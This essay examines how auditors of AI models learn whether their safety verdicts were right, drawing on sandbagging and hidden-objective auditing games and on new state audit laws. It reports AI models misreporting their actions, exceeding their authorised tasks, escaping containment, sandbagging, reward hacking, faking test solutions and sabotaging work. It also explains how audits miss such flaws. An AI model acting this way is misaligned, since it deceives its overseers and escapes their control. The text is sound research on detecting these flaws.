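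The researchers allowed for this by also counting new features that the same developers opened. AI-written changes were followed by both more bug fixes and more new features, and the two differences were nearly the same size. So developers who had just merged AI-written code were busier in general, and there was no clear sign that they had more to repair. To give reviewers useful feedback, the company would have to check whether a fix altered the same lines as the change the reviewers had approved, and the researchers did not have data that detailed.

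Automated tests provide faster feedback than reverts or bug fixes, but only on the faults they cover. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers who supervised AI coding tools assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This habit is understandable, because a failed test usually does indicate a fault, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the code is correct, particularly that it is free of security flaws, which ordinary tests often don't check for.

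A company could counter this by having a security specialist check random samples of approved and rejected changes and show the original reviewers their mistakes. The company in He and colleagues' study instead began to let some changes through after only an automated review. If one of those changes later fails, no reviewer can learn that they misjudged it, because no person reviewed it.

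## What auditors of AI models learn about their verdicts

Someone who judges AI models may wait a decade to hear of one failure, while a code reviewer may hear of a dozen reverted changes a year. Suppose an auditor assesses four models a year, and one model in 50 would cause serious harm if released. An auditor who approved every model would wait more than twelve years, on average, for the first failure. After five years, this auditor would have a two-in-three chance of having no failures on record.

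Each model is also new, so the danger signs that an auditor learned from one may be missing from the next. The verdict also affects the outcome. If an auditor warns that a model ignores instructions and the developer retrains it before release, the released model may behave well, and the warning will look like a false alarm to anyone who doesn't know about the retraining.

Some verdicts are hard to prove wrong because of their wording. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. This verdict is consistent with either a year without catastrophe or a single disaster. Only a long series of verdicts, each with a probability attached, could show whether the auditors underestimated or overestimated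 the risk.

### Four combinations of verdict and decision

Auditors, like raters, get selective feedback, but the developer, not the auditor, decides what happens to the model. The developer may withhold a model the auditor thought safe or release one the auditor thought dangerous.

| Verdict | Decision | What the auditor can observe | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Released | Incidents in public use, if someone notices and reports them | Whether a quiet period means that the model is safe |
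| Safe | Withheld | Further tests and use inside the company | Any harm that public use would have caused |
| Unsafe | Released, perhaps with restrictions | Incidents, which would support the verdict | Whether a quiet period means that the verdict was wrong or that the restrictions worked |
| Unsafe | Withheld | Further tests and use inside the company | Whether the verdict was a false alarm |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes close to the third combination. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), it was the company's first model to cross its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and OpenAI initially limited it to businesses so that they could fix weaknesses. "Critical" describes what the model can do, not whether releasing it in any form would be unsafe. But if no serious attack follows, nobody will know whether the restrictions worked or the model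 was less dangerous than OpenAI thought.

Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, belongs to the fourth. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it in September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report did not identify.

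Another team could easily check part of OpenAI's judgment by rerunning the evaluations to see whether the model misreports its actions. But the decision also depended on a prediction about how the model would behave with ChatGPT's users, and public use will never test that prediction. If OpenAI repairs the model and releases the repaired version, the public will be using a different model from the one it evaluated.

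OpenAI would find it especially hard to notice if it had been too cautious in withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, because people don't complain about losing a model they have never tried. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task gets difficult, so users missed out on that improvement.

### Incidents as feedback on earlier assessments

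Even when something goes wrong, auditors may not be able to tell which judgment was mistaken. In the summer of 2026, according to Free Press Journal, two OpenAI models escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Another model, which Rai describes as experimental, accessed the database of Australia's health system. If a model breaks out during testing, whoever thought the test environment was secure was wrong. People who assessed how the model treats ordinary users may have been right, because they were answering a different question.

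The feedback can also come late. Rai reports that OpenAI was still reviewing its newer models' actions in September and said it could uncover more incidents. Until someone has searched the records, the absence of known incidents is only weak evidence that a model behaved well.

Feedback was much faster on 20 September, when an OpenAI model in training reached a public chatbot although it should have been working offline. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. This was prompt and unequivocal feedback for anyone who had judged that the model couldn't get online. OpenAI could get it because it was monitoring the model, which an outside auditor usually can't do once a model is in public use.

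Even a direct comparison between an earlier assessment and later evidence can be inconclusive. In its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI states that the model is better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI repeats this in the system card, the safety document it publishes with a model, and refers to a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding tool, Codex. But according to Mint, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported later in September that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to attack software supply chains without authorisation in AISI's simulations.

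AISI's result and OpenAI's assessment could both be right, though they seem to conflict. A model may stay within its instructions more often on everyday programming tasks and still break them more often in hacking exercises. It may also complete more attacks because it is more capable, without attempting more. To learn from such a disagreement, an auditor would have to state in advance which tasks a claim covers and what result would contradict it.

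### Hidden flaws with known answers

Researchers can train a flaw into a model and ask auditors to find it, rather than wait for incidents. Because the researchers know the flaw, they can reveal it as soon as the exercise ends. Marks and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, using a model that secretly pursued reward hacking, or earning high scores in training by unintended means. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams detected the hidden objective.

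That exercise did not include harmless models designed to provoke false alarms, so nobody could tell from its result whether a team simply suspected everything. The hit rate in threat image projection at airports has the same limitation. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, added such harmless models to an exercise on sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities by doing worse on tests than it could. The researchers worked at AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI.

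A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged unless their input contained a secret trigger. Two of the three harmless ones had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. A blue team of three or four people spent 160 person-hours trying to identify the sandbagging models. They had full copies of the models, so they could read answers, try different prompts and examine internal activity. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, they could also train the models. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging.

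| Model | The truth | After 160 person-hours | After 80 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two by the end of the second. Guessing would get two and a half right on average, although five models are too few to show that the team did worse than chance. After the first phase, the team wrote that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

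The average squared error of the team's probabilities was 0.63 in the first phase and 0.45 in the second. Answering "50%" for every model would have given 0.25. But the team probably exaggerated its confidence, because it could win only by giving every sandbagging model a probability of at least 90%.

Yew was a copy of a small, harmless model that the team already had for comparison, padded with layers that did nothing. The padding made Yew look larger, so the team expected it to do better and became suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed. These auditors were looking for sandbagging and mistook ordinary incompetence for it, unlike baggage screeners, who come to expect nothing because they rarely see a weapon.

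More work made one verdict worse. In the first phase, the team rightly suspected Oak of sandbagging. It then trained Oak on other tests, saw no improvement on the test Oak was sandbagging, and lowered its estimated probability of sandbagging to 49%. Training on the sandbagged test would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, but the team ran out of time.

The blue team had received outcome feedback before this game, after a 40-hour practice round with simpler models. In that round, it read the models' answers and tried different prompts. It detected one of two sandbagging models, grew moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the harmless ones. In the final game, it relied mainly on the same methods, which Taylor and colleagues blame for its failure in the first phase. Success in practice may have made those methods look more reliable than they were. The red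 team had also learned from the practice round, and trained its new sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model.

The team gave little weight to the probes it had built to recognise deception, though they were right about Cedar. Probes are simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. These gave high readings for Cedar on many tests, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the team couldn't establish how far to trust them. A record of their past successes and failures might have shown how reliable they were.

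An easier exercise at Anthropic went much better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work but did not train them to hide it, and added two models without this training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of test conversations, and Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to review the results. Bowman classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two.

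In its own report, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had almost always flagged the sabotage when summarizing individual conversations, but it lost these findings when it averaged over thousands of them. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. The chance of getting all five models right by coin toss is 1 in 32, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Still, the result comes from one auditor looking for one fairly obvious kind of flaw.

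Planted flaws could give auditors far more practice than real releases do. A team of four works 160 person-hours a week, so it could judge five models a week, or about 250 a year, and learn the answers at the end of each week. Preparing that many models would take a lot of work, and it is unclear whether auditors would improve. The sandbagging exercise can't be used to tell, because its second game was much harder than its first. Nor can the study by Treutlein and colleagues, who ran only one game.

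People also can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, to examine 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The investigator audited each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per audit. When it could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of audits. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second AI model to write varied openings for the audited model to continue. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so these rates don't measure false alarms.

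### Whether the skill carries over to natural flaws

A high success rate may depend on how the researchers planted the flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents that described the flaw and others on examples of it, then used a weaker or a stronger method to stop them from confessing. On the group of models that was easiest to audit, the best tool succeeded in 86.6% of audits. On the hardest group, the average across tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows whether natural flaws are more like those in the easiest group or the hardest.

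Some planted flaws are easy to find because the models' replies mention them. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested an auditing agent on models with planted biases. The more readily a model voiced its bias, the more often the agent identified it from conversation, with a rank correlation of 0.79 (1 is a perfect match). For gender bias, one tool also revealed less about models that kept more of their original conversational quality. A model that seems normal in other ways may therefore be harder to audit, although the study did not find this pattern for racial bias.

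Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones because researchers usually add them with a short burst of training on one subject. This changes a small and recognisable part of the model, while a natural flaw may be more diffuse. But red teams hide their flaws deliberately, which may make them harder to find than flaws that arise by accident. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model which had to reason about when to sandbag might reveal its plan in writing, whereas theirs had learned to sandbag without reasoning. Planted flaws could therefore be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so we can't simply adjust an auditor's score on them up or down to estimate how well the auditor would find natural flaws.

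Scoring is also a problem, because the "right answer" includes only the flaws that researchers planted. In the exercise at Anthropic, one of the two supposedly benign models gave a clearly false and misleading report when acting as a monitor. Bowman treated this as a red flag, which seems sensible even though nobody had trained the model to behave this way. AuditBench would give an investigator no credit for finding a real but unplanted flaw like this one. Auditors who trained on such scores could learn to ignore the unplanted flaws they are supposed to find.

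There is some evidence that the same tools work on both planted and unplanted behaviours. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that one of Anthropic's automated agents found seven of ten planted behaviours. Another found unplanted behaviours that Anthropic described in the Claude 4 system card, including the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. These results show that automated audits can detect unplanted behaviours, but not what share of them the audits miss.

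Researchers could measure that share with old models. They would mix models whose flaws were discovered only after release with models that had caused no known trouble in years of use, then give them all to auditors who had not heard about the flaws. Well-known incidents would be useless, and an auditor that is itself an AI might have seen even obscure ones in its training data.

### What the new audit laws record

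Two American states adopted rules for AI auditors in 2026. Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires large developers of the most advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), this duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of such models. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before it became law, adds that the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result.

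The auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and assesses the developer's internal controls, but does not judge whether a model is safe. A developer could comply fully and still release a model that harms people, and the auditor's report of compliance would still be correct. The work is more like a financial auditor's check of what customers owe than a search for fraud, so auditors may well become good at it. The danger is that they or the public will mistake this skill for an ability to judge safety.

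The act does preserve the verdicts. Each report must describe the audit's methods and carry the lead auditor's signature, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same two offices within 72 hours of learning of them, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology reseller.

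The two offices will therefore receive both the verdicts and notice of many of the events that could test them. But none of these summaries mentions a duty to compare the verdicts with those events, or to tell auditors what happened later. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the act gives no state body an explicit right to the full reports, so anyone who tried to make the comparison might have to work from redacted ones.

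California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, which establishes how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. In a version of AB 1405 that CalMatters summarises, a state agency may investigate alleged breaches of the bill's rules, and may remove auditors from the registry and refer them to the attorney general for such breaches. The summary does not mention mistaken verdicts. The registry would be a natural place to list each auditor's past verdicts beside later incidents, but CalMatters does not mention such a list.

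Such a record would have to pool the work of many auditors. Suppose auditors say that each model has a 5% chance of a serious incident within a year, when the true chance is 15%. An auditor who judges four models a year for three years would see 1.8 incidents on average instead of the predicted 0.6, and chance could easily hide the difference. Five such auditors together would see an average of nine incidents instead of the predicted three, which would usually be enough to reveal the error.

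### Explicit methods and teams

Auditors could reply that poor feedback matters less to them because they don't judge models by intuition. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report, it worked from unredacted documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Anthropic had also commissioned an internal review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes oversight as work for several layers of people, some of whom check single outputs while others look for patterns over weeks or enforce regulations.

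This reply is partly convincing, because Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition. A procedure can also have a longer track record than any person could. The investigator in AuditBench carried out 896 audits with each set of tools. At four models a year, a human auditor would need 224 years to do as many. An auditor who adopts a tested tool can rely on its record, at least for the kinds of flaw it was tested on.

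But someone still has to choose the methods and interpret the results. The blue team in the sandbagging exercise had several members and explicit methods, yet it trusted prompts that misled it and gave little weight to probes that were right about Cedar. Sheshadri and colleagues saw a similar weakness in their AI investigator. One planted behaviour was to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. A tool pointed to internal features related to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

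A team of reviewers offers little protection against error if its members make the same mistakes. METR's reviewers were independent of Anthropic, but the company supplied the nonpublic evidence, so they could also have missed anything it had overlooked. Gaube and colleagues propose assessing oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This is the right standard, but auditors rarely observe that outcome. The researchers also acknowledge that the conditions for effective oversight are not yet understood.

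Explicit methods are most useful when they remove the need for a difficult verdict. Taylor and colleagues found that training a sandbagging model on just one correct answer brought out its full ability on that test. Some harmless models improved too, one by ten percentage points, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. An auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be doesn't need that proof, because the score after training shows what the model can do whether or not it was sandbagging. The method may work less well on a model that sandbags to protect its own goals, because such a model might resist the training in ways that a model with a planted trigger does not.
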